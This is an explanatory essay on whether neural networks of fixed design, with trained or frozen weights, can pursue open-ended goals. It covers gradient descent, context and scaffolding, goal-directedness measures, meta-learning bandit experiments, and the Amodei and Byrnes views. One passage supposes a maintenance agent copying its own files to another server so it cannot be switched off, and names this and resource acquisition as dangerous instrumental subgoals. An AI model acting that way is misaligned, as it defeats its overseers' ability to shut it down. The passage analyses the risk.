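# Can a fixed neural network, trained only by adjusting its weights, pursue open-ended goals?

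## What the claim says: architecture, weights, context and scaffolding

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Engineers design its architecture, which consists of the number of layers, the connections between them and the operation each one performs. The weights are adjustable numbers that set how much each input counts at each step, and a large network has billions of them. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. Developers usually freeze the weights once training ends, so every user then runs the same network.

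Most AI agents in use in 2026 are built on large language models, which are neural networks with a fixed layout, trained only by adjusting their weights. A language model reads text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that surrounding software runs repeatedly, with tools such as a command line or a browser attached. People give these agents jobs that last hours or days. Researchers disagree about whether such a network can keep pursuing a goal over long stretches and in unfamiliar situations, and whether it could ever take up a goal that nobody gave it. They disagree partly because they understand the claim that it can pursue open-ended goals in different ways.

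A company might ask an agent to maintain a software project for as long as the project exists, fixing the bugs that users report and keeping the code working as the libraries it depends on change. What would have to be true of the network for this to work?

### How training changes the weights

Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the layers relate the tokens to one another, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This produces gibberish when the weights are random, and training the weights lets the same architecture produce working code.

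Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if a given weight rose slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the fraction is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight $w$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

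A network with a single weight can illustrate the rule. Let the output be $w$ times the input, and suppose that for the input 2 the right output is 6. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls as the weight rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. Another step brings the weight to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the slope is zero and the weight stops moving. A learning rate of 0.3 would have moved the weight to 5.8 on the first step, further from 3 than where it started.

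A real training run applies the same rule to billions of weights at once. The rule doesn't add layers or connections, but it can drive a weight close to zero, which effectively switches that connection off. Training therefore determines which connections matter among those the fixed architecture allows.

Language models usually go through two kinds of training, and the difference between them matters for goals. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text. At every position, the right answer is the token that comes next in the text, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

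In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task and receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, so the network doesn't need a correct answer to copy. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, used a common method called GRPO, with sixteen parallel attempts at each task. The update counts each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in the company's project, and four attempts pass the tests and score 1 while twelve fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so a passing attempt counts +0.75 and a failing one −0.25, and the gradient step shifts probability from the failing sequences of actions toward the passing ones. If all sixteen fail, every difference is zero and the weights don't change.

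Both procedures end in the same kind of weight update. However, a person chose the reward, and in that sense it assigns a goal. We cannot infer from the update rule whether the trained network then pursues that goal or only has habits that happened to earn reward during training.

### Where a deployed agent keeps its state

Suppose that on Monday the maintenance agent finds out that the project's tests fail on Windows unless someone sets a certain variable. On Friday that fact could be in the weights, if someone has run gradient descent on the record of Monday's work. It could be in the context (the text and data the model can read while producing its next output), if Monday's session is still open and the passage containing the fact has not dropped out. Or it could be in a file on disk.

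The context has a maximum size, called the context window. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes a session that is nearing the limit and a fresh context starts from the summary. Another is to keep notes outside the window. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, loads a file named CLAUDE.md into the context at the start, and a developer can have an agent keep its own notes file.

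Summaries lose details, and it is hard to predict which ones a later step will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that therefore keeps the whole record of events in a log outside the context window, from which the system can retrieve any part. If the program that runs the model crashes, a new copy resumes from the last event in the log. The software around a model that runs it in a loop and supplies tools, memory and instructions is called scaffolding, or a harness in benchmark reports.

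A note on disk does not affect the network's output until its text, or the result of something it triggered, enters the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues therefore count only two routes, the context and the weights, by which experience can affect a model of fixed architecture. Text in the context needs no training and is usable on the next task, but it competes for limited space, and the model has to process it again whenever it is used. Information stored in the weights takes up no context, but updating the weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can worsen performance on another.

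*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments whose makers sign as the CLE Team, puts this bookkeeping into one line:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is everything the agent retains outside them, $e$ is new experience and $U$ is the update procedure. If the weights are frozen, the left-hand side becomes $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$. The agent may still get better at its job, but only through changes in $s$.

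### Three readings of the claim

The sentence "a fixed network can pursue open-ended goals" covers at least three claims, depending on what may change after release.

| Reading | What may change during use | Monday's discovery, on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Continual training: a fixed architecture whose weights training updates indefinitely | Weights and context | In the weights, if the update captured it |
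| (b) Frozen network: trained once, then adapting only in its context | Context | Gone, unless the same context is still open |
| (c) Scaffolded network: a frozen network inside software that stores and reloads information | Context and external files | In a file, useful if something loads it |

In some of their experiments, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained models continually on a small scale, updating the weights after every round of attempts. They trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of extra weights alongside the original ones. Using an adapter need not change the model's final architecture, because engineers can add its values into the original weight matrices.

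*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) states the frozen-network reading plainly, describing a language model in use as "a fixed map from context to next-token distribution". The model's behaviour can still change, because its input changes at every step. The maintenance agent may handle a bug differently after reading the project's history, even though its weights are the same. Researchers call improvement of this kind in-context learning, and how far it can replace weight updates is an empirical question. *Continual Learning Exam* evaluates scaffolded networks, whose weights stay frozen while the harness carries memories and skills from one task to the next.

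An objection to one reading of the claim may not apply to the others. Amayuelas and colleagues object that whatever a model picks up in its context disappears when the context does. This is a serious problem for a frozen network on its own but a much less serious one for a scaffolded network, as they acknowledge. They say that WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses about its environment while its weights stay fixed, meets four of their five conditions for curiosity, including lasting improvement. Against continual training, they argue instead that reinforcement learning currently happens before deployment, so it can't help with what the agent has just observed. This is an objection to current practice, and a lab could answer it by training during deployment.

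*Continual Learning Exam* recounts experiments from 1989 which found that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before, an effect known as catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. Defenders of continual training have to address this problem, whereas a network whose weights never change cannot forget in that way. A critic who points out that the notes file did all the remembering has a point against the frozen network, but also concedes most of what a defender of the scaffolded reading claims.

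### Goal-directed behaviour

It is not obvious what it means for a network to have a goal. One testable definition is that a system's behaviour is goal-directed when an observer can predict it better by assuming that the system chooses actions to bring about an outcome than without that assumption. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

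MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. An investigator first picks a candidate goal and writes it as a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes. The next step is to construct a family of model agents that pursue $U$ with every possible degree of success and are otherwise as random as they can be. The investigator then finds the member of the family that best predicts what the real system does, and measures how far its predictions beat blind guessing:

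$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the real system's behaviour, $\pi'$ ranges over the family of model agents, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

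Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and then moves left or right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the model agent that predicts it best does the same, and its predictions have an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing left or right with equal probability gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

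A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from chance. Longer tasks allow higher scores, since each decision can add evidence. The score also depends on which outcome the investigator chooses to measure. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model against its own text would tell us little. For the maintenance agent, the sensible outcomes to measure are states of the project, such as whether the tests pass.

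Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this kind confuse goal-directedness with ability. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities toward a given goal. Their scale runs from 0, what the agent would achieve by acting at random, to 1, what it would achieve by using its abilities fully. An agent that can get 10 points but gets 6, and would get 2 by acting at random, scores 0.5. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 estimated the height of a block reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower.

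The two definitions can disagree about the same agent. A clumsy agent that does its best gets a full score under Everitt and colleagues' definition but may score low on MEG, because its actions look nearly random. MEG's predictive definition is the better starting point for asking whether a fixed network *can* pursue a goal, since it does not require a prior list of the system's abilities. But a clumsy agent can still have a goal, so failure at a long task is weak evidence that the goal was absent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem and supplements behavioural tests with probes, which check whether the network's internal activity contains information about the goal.

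### Open-endedness

In ordinary speech, an open-ended task is one with no set end. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define the term more strictly in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine a system that produces a series of artifacts (inventions, programs, strategies) and an observer who tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

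Novelty requires that, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always comes later: for every $t$ and every $T > t$ there is a later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Learnability requires that seeing more of the series makes later items easier to predict: for $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.

A television showing random static fails the novelty requirement because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and then has nothing left to discover. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the television fails the learnability requirement. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who is watching and for how long. In an example discussed by Hughes and colleagues, AdA, an agent trained on a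 space of 25 billion simulated task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. They attribute the leveling off to limits in the richness of the tasks and the size of the network. Continual training therefore does not guarantee open-endedness, and a network's fixed size can be part of the reason.

Hughes and colleagues argue that present-day language models fail the test because they learned from a fixed body of data, and an observer who has modelled that data will eventually stop being surprised. As they acknowledge, this conclusion applies fully to the frozen network but much less to the other readings. Developers retrain models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions with the world. New material can also enter through the context, and an external check can separate good recombinations from bad ones.

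A system can be open-ended in this sense while its goal never changes. One of their positive examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Throughout training it was trying to win at Go, and it kept producing strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from. "Open-ended goals" may therefore mean either a single goal with no end point or an unending supply of new goals. Maintaining a software project for as long as it exists is a goal with no end point, and it doesn't require the agent to set itself new goals.

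### Assigned goals, subgoals and self-originated goals

An assigned goal, such as "Maintain this project", can come from a user, a prompt or a training reward. To pursue it, the agent adopts subgoals, such as reproducing a bug, writing a test that exposes it and finding out which library update caused it. The agent may adopt a subgoal that no person thought of, but it still does so as a means to the assigned goal.

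Subgoals can be stored outside the network. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a web-development project in which an agent, in its first session, expands a one-line request into a file of more than 200 required features, all marked as failing. The agent works through the list in later sessions. The subgoals are saved in the file, so they remain available after the context that produced them is gone.

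A task in *Continual Learning Exam* resembles the maintenance example. A chip team still uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent must identify which later fixes matter, diagnose a faulty counter, port the fixes to the old version, satisfy a security reviewer, and write up the known faults for customers. People supply all five assignments, and the agent works out many of the steps between them.

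A self-originated goal is one that was not assigned and does not serve an assigned goal. If the maintenance agent began spending its computing time on a history of programming languages that did nothing for the project, that would be a candidate. If it copied its own files to a second server, the copying may be a subgoal of its job, since an agent that has been switched off cannot fix bugs, even though copying looks more like a will of its own. Safety researchers call such aims convergent instrumental subgoals because they help with almost any goal. These subgoals, which also include acquiring resources, can be dangerous even though they are not self-originated.

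Behaviour alone often fails to separate these cases, and MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that shows why. If a system's decisions affect the final outcome only through some intermediate outcome, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the final one. For example, if an agent's work reaches customers only through whether the tests pass, the agent will look at least as intent on passing tests as on serving customers, whichever it was after. Finding out which requires breaking the link, for instance by giving the agent a test that passes only if the software gets worse, and seeing what it does.

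Training also makes it harder to tell whether a goal is self-originated. If reinforcement learning rewarded the network for passing tests, a fixation on tests is an assigned goal, even though no user mentioned them. A goal absorbed from human writing in pretraining is harder to classify. It technically meets the definition of self-originated, because nobody assigned it and it may serve no assignment, but it still came from other people. Evidence for self-originated goals will be more convincing if it rules out this source.

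Available accounts suggest that current systems mostly choose only subgoals. Amayuelas and colleagues observe that automated discovery systems such as AlphaEvolve choose which candidates to examine next, within a fixed problem set by humans. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks the capabilities of learning agents in five tiers. The top tier is for agents that set their own research goals, and the tier below is for agents that design their own investigations of a problem someone else has supplied. The paper places Claude Cowork and Codex, two commercial agents, on the bottom tier, with early signs of the next one up.

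## The case that training is enough

The most optimistic answer is that a network of fixed design needs only training. On this view, given enough experience and a suitable objective, the weights will come to encode the abilities needed to pursue a goal over the long run. People who hold this view disagree about when training can stop. Some envision an agent that keeps learning for as long as it exists, while others think training can produce a network that can still learn after its weights are frozen.

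### One reward in a rich environment

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving to maximise reward. Researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling objects correctly for vision or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues argue that a rich enough environment makes these separate objectives unnecessary. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger still has to tell good nuts from bad ones, control its limbs, remember where it buried its stores and bluff rivals who might steal them.

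"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo, as its main example. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero learned all of these from that one signal, and the same method produced a different set of skills in chess.

In a thought experiment from the paper, an agent earns +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may need to find pebble beaches, understand the tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles and eventually build a company that collects pebbles. The goal never changes and has no end point, but the agent keeps finding new subgoals that serve it. The hypothesis does not involve goals that nobody assigned. The closest it comes is an internal reward that the designer chooses as a means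 to a further aim, much as hunger serves an animal's reproduction.

Silver and colleagues describe an agent that never stops learning, so their argument supports continual training. They reason that a long-lived agent could meet far more situations than it has the capacity to prepare for, so it has to acquire knowledge as it goes. An early human, for example, might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, take up hunting or farming, or go blind, and each life calls for different detailed knowledge. They are sceptical about learning from a fixed body of data, which they think mostly helps with problems that the data already largely solve. A large record of squirrels gathering nuts, for instance, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They also allow that learning may build new structure as well as adjust parameters, so they don't insist on a fixed architecture.

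TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless and complained that its proponents repeat it without specific evidence. This criticism is partly fair. It is close to true by definition that an agent that can always adjust its behaviour to get more reward will eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment keeps requiring. But the claim that a practical agent will do this with a feasible amount of experience could turn out to be false. Silver and colleagues offer that claim as a conjecture, do not guarantee how much experience it would take, and acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the natural world.

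A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes a different part of the thesis, the use of a single number as the reward. It focuses on vector rewards, which keep several objectives separate. *Reward is enough* had already noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. For the software-maintenance agent, someone would have to decide how much weight to give a program's speed relative to its security.

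### How a frozen network can learn

If the weights stop changing, something else has to change for the agent to adapt. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used meta-reinforcement learning to show how training can bring this about. They trained networks on a family of related tasks, so that the weights came to encode a way of learning new tasks from that family.

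Both groups used recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers, the internal state, from each step to the next. Two functions describe such a network:

$$s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $s_t$ is the state, $y_t$ is the output and $w$ is the weights. Freezing the weights fixes the functions $f$ and $g$, but the state still changes with each input. The state plays the same role as a language model's context.

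Training goes as follows:

1. The software picks a task at random from the family, for example a maze with a new layout, and clears the network's state.
2. The network acts. At every step its input includes its previous action and the reward that followed.
3. The network keeps its state while it works on this task, through several attempts if the task allows them. Whatever it picked up on its first run through the maze can still affect its second.
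4. Gradient descent updates the weights to increase the total reward over the whole encounter with the task.
5. The software clears the state and picks another task.

The fourth step explains why the network learns to explore. Looking around the maze takes time on the first run but saves more on the second, and the update is based on both runs. Nothing in the input identifies the task, so the network can do well only by inferring the kind of task from its own actions and rewards.

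After training the network on many thousands of tasks, the researchers freeze its weights and test it on new tasks. The network learned slowly during training, when gradient descent changed its weights, but it now learns within seconds through changes in its state. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, its test performance fell to chance.

### A worked example with two slot machines

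The simplest family of tasks is the two-armed bandit. A player has a limited number of pulls on a slot machine with two arms, A and B, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Suppose that across the family, each arm's probability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

The best policy then depends only on four counts: the wins and losses on A and the wins and losses on B. The order in which they came doesn't matter, and in a game of fixed length the counts also determine how many pulls remain. After $W$ wins and $L$ losses on an arm, the player should estimate its chance of paying out as

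$$\frac{W+1}{W+L+2}$$

If A has won three times and lost twice, and the player has never tried B, the estimates are 4/7, or about 0.57, for A and 1/2 for B. With one pull left, the player should choose A.

With ten pulls left, staying with A throughout would win 5.71 times on average. The player could instead try B once, then stay with it if it wins and go back to A if it loses. The first pull has a 0.5 chance of winning. A win would raise the estimate for B to 2/3, while the estimate for A would stay at 4/7, so the other nine pulls would average 0.62 wins each. The expected total is 6.07. Trying B is better, even though its initial estimate is lower, because enough pulls remain to use the result.

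A network with fixed weights can play this way if its state stores the four counts. The function $g$ adds one to the appropriate count after each pull, and $f$ turns the counts into a choice. The network explores early in the game and settles on the better arm later because the counts change, while $f$ and $g$ stay the same.

Nobody programs these counters, so whether training produces them has to be tested. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave theoretical reasons to expect that it would. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on fourteen small tasks with known best solutions, four of them bandits. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal player. The study also fitted a translation between the ideal player's counts and the network's state, and the translated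 states mostly led to the same choices. Comparing choices was necessary because the states of untrained networks often matched the counts about as well.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 games of 100 pulls each and tested it on 300 new games with its weights frozen. It did better than two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems, but not as well as the Gittins index, an optimal method for these games. Their figures come from the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration probably did worse.

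Duan and colleagues used more arms and longer games. The table gives average winnings in some of their settings.

| Setting | Random choice | Gittins index (approximate) | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell behind the Gittins method in the hardest setting. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to copy the method's choices, and it then performed as well as the method. The architecture was therefore capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find the weights for it. So when a trained network falls short at a long task, its fixed architecture is not necessarily the cause.

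Frozen networks can also seek out information they need. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a machine had eleven arms and the network had five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the amount revealed which arm paid 5. Searching the ten arms one by one earns 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times earns about 20.6, and the trained network had learned to do this. Nobody had specified the subgoal of finding the best arm, but it served the assigned goal of earning reward.

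A further experiment tested for something like planning. The network chose between two options, each of which usually led to a different place but occasionally led to the other option's usual place. One place gave a reward far more often than the other. Suppose an option leads to the place it rarely reaches, and the player is rewarded there. A player acting on habit repeats the choice, whereas a player who understands the layout switches to the option that usually leads there. The frozen network switched, although the algorithm that trained it did no planning. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other explanations, but researchers have since found more direct evidence of planning inside trained networks.

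### Tasks outside the training family

The network's way of learning depends on the tasks it was trained on. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on machines whose two arms, A and B, were linked, so that if one paid out 80 per cent of the time, the other paid out 20 per cent. A loss on A is then as good a sign for B as a win on B. That inference is wrong on a machine with independent arms, where both may pay badly. Every network trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than a network trained on independent arms.

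The networks generalised to some extent. Those trained only on linked machines where one arm paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10, or 75 and 25, also did well when the odds could take any value, provided the arms were still linked. Networks trained only on a harder split, 60 and 40, did relatively poorly on the other linked machines.

Duan and colleagues saw a similar mixture in their mazes. They trained a network on small mazes, giving it two attempts at each. In new mazes of the same size, its successful routes took 52 steps on average on the first attempt and 39 on the second. In larger mazes the average fell from 180 to 152, so what it had learned about searching partly carried over. But when the researchers allowed five attempts, more than it had in training, the routes got no shorter after the second. The network also occasionally forgot where the target was and searched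 for it again. The researchers thought that better reinforcement learning would help, and that extremely long tasks might also need a better architecture.

All of this limits what we can conclude about the maintenance agent from the bandit example. A library might change in a way unlike anything in training, and the way of learning that the agent acquired in training might not suit the change. The bandit network also receives a clear reward after every pull, whereas a maintainer may wait months to find out that a repair was a mistake. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that learning inside a frozen network can ever replace weight updates over long periods.

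### The Adaptive Agent

Someone who thinks training is enough can reply that the training family should be much larger. This was still mostly an aspiration in 2020, when *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* reported near-optimal results on simple reinforcement learning tasks and left complex ones to future research. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team took up the problem in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which introduced AdA, the agent whose new abilities Hughes and colleagues later discussed.

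AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has a goal, such as bringing certain objects together, and rules about what happens when objects meet. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube may replace them both. The software can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent has to experiment. An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. During training, AdA had up to six attempts at a task before the software cleared its memory.

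Most tasks picked at random would be too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so the team used an automatic curriculum. One version decided whether a task was worth training on by comparing AdA's score with that of an agent that did nothing. Another kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned from a small network that the team had already trained, which helped them train models with more than 500 million parameters.

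With its weights frozen, AdA could work out the hidden rules of new, hand-written tasks. It typically experimented, found a solution and then improved on it, all within minutes. The team found that it adapted about as quickly as trained human players. Plain recurrent networks of the kind used in 2016 could not adapt in this world, but networks that could look back over stored experience did, and a variant of the transformer did best.

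AdA is good evidence that learning inside a frozen network can extend well beyond slot machines. The tests were new to AdA, but they took place in the same world as its training, with the same kinds of objects and rules, and the agent received its goal as an input. The tests did not measure how well it would adapt to a different kind of world.

Developers of language models have since taken a similar approach on a much larger scale. They train a model on much of what people have written, and they expect the trained model to adapt to a new job by reading about it.

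### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this approach in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He has believed since 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic factors, chiefly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scales.

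Amodei's argument begins with generalisation. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow body of mostly literary text and generalised poorly to other kinds. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a broad sample of the internet and generalised much better. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by in effect performing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen. He thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

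Patel asked why companies pay for training environments that teach a model to use particular office programs if the model will soon be able to learn them on the job. Amodei answered that the purpose is variety, and that developers don't expect to cover every skill in reinforcement learning, just as they don't expect to cover every possible sentence in pretraining.

The second part of the argument is that a model adapts to what it reads in its context. With a context of a million tokens, it can take in what a person would need days or weeks to read. Amodei thinks broad training and this in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning AI systems that have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners and can do any work a person does on a computer.

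He said that he didn't know this for sure and that there might be gaps. He described in-context learning as somewhat weaker and shorter-term than the learning people do on the job. He also called it a puzzle that models need trillions of words of training when people need so few, and suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution. Although he thinks continual learning may be unnecessary, he said that Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

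Patel objected that he had no way to help a language model improve over time, as he could with an employee. A model might pick clips from a transcript reasonably well, but his human video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. Amodei pointed to programming, where he rarely heard customers complain that a model lacked a year's familiarity with their code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as an external memory, and most jobs have nothing like it.

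Amodei argued that this supports his view. If reading the codebase gives the model what a new employee would take six months to learn, then in this case context has replaced learning on the job. His reply shows that a model can acquire knowledge of a particular workplace without any change to its weights. But this works only if someone has written that knowledge down and the files stay available outside the network. In programming, then, Amodei is defending a frozen network with a good external record, which is close to the scaffolded reading of the claim.

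Patel and Amodei also disagreed about how well this works in practice. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on projects they already knew, felt more productive with AI but got about 20 per cent less done. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and he estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. His company sells such a model. His estimate also covers the models' general usefulness, so it can't show whether they would have been more useful if they had been familiar with a project.

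The maintenance agent's discovery about Windows is an easy case for Amodei, since one line in the project's instructions preserves it. An editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy is a harder case, because much of it may never have been written down. Amodei answered that a model with full use of a computer could study past edits, read viewers' comments on earlier interviews, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He guessed that models would manage this within one to three years, but called this a hunch with roughly even odds.

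## The case that the weights must keep changing

Patel's video editors improve over months, and much of what they learn is never written down. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an agent can learn this way only if its weights keep changing. He doubts that learning inside a frozen network can last, and he gave his reasons in March 2026, partly in response to Amodei's suggestion that longer contexts might replace learning on the job.

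### What Byrnes counts as learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning broadly, as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. An agent that keeps improving its file of notes could meet that definition. Byrnes uses the term "real" continual learning for something more demanding. His standard examples are AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games.

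In one of those games, Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The deep Q-network reads the screen and estimates how much reward will follow each possible move. After a move, the training software compares the estimate with a slightly better informed one:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new screen, $Q(s',a')$ is the network's estimate for making move $a'$ from there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the network estimated 2.0 for moving left, the ball then broke a brick worth 1, and the best estimate on the new screen is 1.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. The estimate was below the target, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise it. The software repeats this process, called temporal-difference learning, millions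 of times.

Such a system can start from random weights and reach expert play, because each thing it learns helps it learn the next. It also finds strategies that nobody has shown it. Byrnes contrasts this with most discussion of language models, which treats continual learning as a problem of losing track of information. A file can hold information such as the maintenance agent's discovery about Windows. But he says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert.

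### The imitation argument

Suppose someone records a deep Q-network as it improves from random to skilled play at Breakout over a million rounds of training. They train a transformer to predict the next move from the record so far, much as pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

Byrnes asks whether the transformer would keep improving over another ten million moves, until it played far better than anything in the record and in a different style. He thinks it wouldn't, even if its context could hold them all.

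His reason is that the two systems store what they learn in different places. The deep Q-network improved because an update rule changed its weights millions of times. The frozen transformer can store what it learns only in its activations, the numbers it computes from its context. To keep learning as the deep Q-network did, it would have to represent another network in those activations, compute millions of updates to that network's weights, and use the result of each update to choose the next move.

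An ideal imitator could do this. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction, considers every computer program that could have produced the data, including the deep Q-network together with its update rule. No real computer can run this method. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, the set of things a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, and selects whichever best matches the record. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that to be a complete second learning algorithm. He argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

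Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics, because the training data contain many people with that knowledge. He doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learns well enough to imitate him after years of work in a field missing from the data. He thinks letting the model write out thousands of steps of reasoning wouldn't help, because the same frozen network has to make sense of each new step. This last claim depends on how much a transformer can compute per step, which a later section covers.

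The argument that the weights must keep changing is a practical one. When a reader suggested a recurrent network whose internal state held a billion numbers, Byrnes agreed that this state could in principle serve as another network's weights. But he strongly doubts that training would ever find such a solution, or that the solution would run without an enormous loss of speed. In support, he notes that researchers who search for new learning algorithms usually adjust only a few settings, because testing each candidate takes so much computation.

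The bandit networks show that this is not a general barrier, since training found weights that let them learn with those weights frozen. Those networks came from reinforcement learning, not imitation, but Byrnes has since said he thinks that kind of training can't produce real continual learning either. He can accept the bandit result because he allows that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates. He and his critics disagree about how far this extends beyond a hundred pulls of a slot machine, whether to minutes in XLand or to years of work.

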